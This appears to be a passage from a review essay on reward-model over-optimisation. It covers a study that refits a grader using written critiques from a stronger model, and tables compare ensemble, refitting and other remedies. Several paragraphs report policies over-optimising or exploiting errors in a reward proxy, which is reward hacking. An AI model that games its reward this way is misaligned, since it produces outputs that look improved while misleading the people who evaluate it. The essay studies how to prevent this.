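A rater who explains what is wrong with an answer gives the reward model far more to learn from than one who only picks the better of two. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) combines written criticism with repeated refitting, for tasks where experts can judge quality but only have time to review very little work.

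A stronger language model served as the expert. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 criticised them and scored them out of 100. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI alignment research, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged them. During training, a weaker grader built from the same model as the policy provided the reward. Periodically, the expert criticised the policy's latest answers, and the researchers used the new criticism to update the grader.

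They first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 scored answers. This raised the average score the expert gave by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They then judged each method that used fewer expert scores by how much of that gain it recovered.

| Method | Gain recovered, stories | Gain recovered, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader, never updated | 8% | 39% |
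| Criticism added to the grader's instructions | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Grader fine-tuned on criticism, less data | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Grader fine-tuned on criticism, more data | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Changing the grader's instructions, for example by adding a rubric, took little effort but soon stopped helping. For research plans, it was no better than leaving the grader unchanged. Fine-tuning the grader worked much better in both experiments. It worked about as well when the grader learned from the expert's written comments without the scores. This is useful because many experts would find it easier to criticise a story than to give it a score out of 100.

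Ye and Benton also trained an ordinary scoring model on the expert's numerical scores for the stories, using as many judgements as the larger fine-tuning run. The policy over-optimised this reward within 200 steps in every round. Each update brought the scoring model back into agreement with the expert, but they soon diverged again. The grader trained on written criticism was much more robust to the same optimisation.

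This is probably the best evidence that the form of the feedback matters as well as its amount. But one grader also wrote out an assessment before giving a score, while the other returned a number immediately, so some of the difference in results may come from the extra reasoning. The scoring model also learned from marks out of 100 rather than comparisons, so the experiment doesn't directly test the kind of reward model that InstructGPT used.

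The 20-fold data saving is measured against a baseline in which an expert scores every training answer. No developer would ask that of people, so the figure does not imply the same saving over an ordinary comparison dataset. Written criticism also takes a person much longer than choosing between two answers. The expert was a language model that both taught the grader and judged the results, so the scores would not reveal that model's biases. Ye and Benton acknowledge that a model is a simplified stand-in for an expert, and they ran each method only once or twice.

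### How the remedies compare

None of these experiments used human judges to evaluate the trained policies. Coste and colleagues, Wolf and colleagues, and Wang, Liu and Blanchet used a gold reward model, while the other three used language-model judges. The results are fairly good evidence that a developer can bring a proxy closer to a stronger model's standard, or keep a policy from exploiting the difference. They are much weaker evidence about misspecification, because if the evaluating model shares an error with the proxy, a policy that exploits the error would appear to have improved.

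The remedies can be combined. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, taking the lowest score among the reward models from successive rounds worked nearly as well as pooling all the comparisons, but only with the larger reward models. REFORM changes only the training data, so a developer could use it with any of the other methods.

| Remedy | Error it targets | Evidence | Judge of the results | Remaining weakness |
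|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, using the lowest score or a disagreement penalty | Errors that differ between reward models | No over-optimisation in best-of-n up to 12,500 answers; PPO also needed a small KL penalty | Gold reward model | Models with the same base and comparisons share errors |
| Minimising worst-case regret | Over-optimisation, without excessive caution | Peak gold gain of 1.43, against 1.27 for GRPO | Gold reward model, also used for tuning | Relies on the reward model's ranking being mostly right |
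| Refitting on new comparisons | Errors on the policy's current answers | No collapse at large KL by the fourth round | Gold reward model, which also supplied the labels | Gains level off after about three rounds; human labels are slow |
| R2M | The same, without new labels | AlpacaEval 2 win rate up from 28.4% to 34.5% | Language models | May reinforce the reward model's own mistakes |
| REFORM | Wrong scores for altered or unusual answers | Smaller average loss of accuracy on altered text | Language models | Finds only some errors; needs full retraining |
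| Written criticism | Too little information in each judgement | 80% to 100% of the possible gain with 3 to 20 times fewer expert judgements | Language model in the expert's role | Takes people longer to write; passes on the expert's biases |
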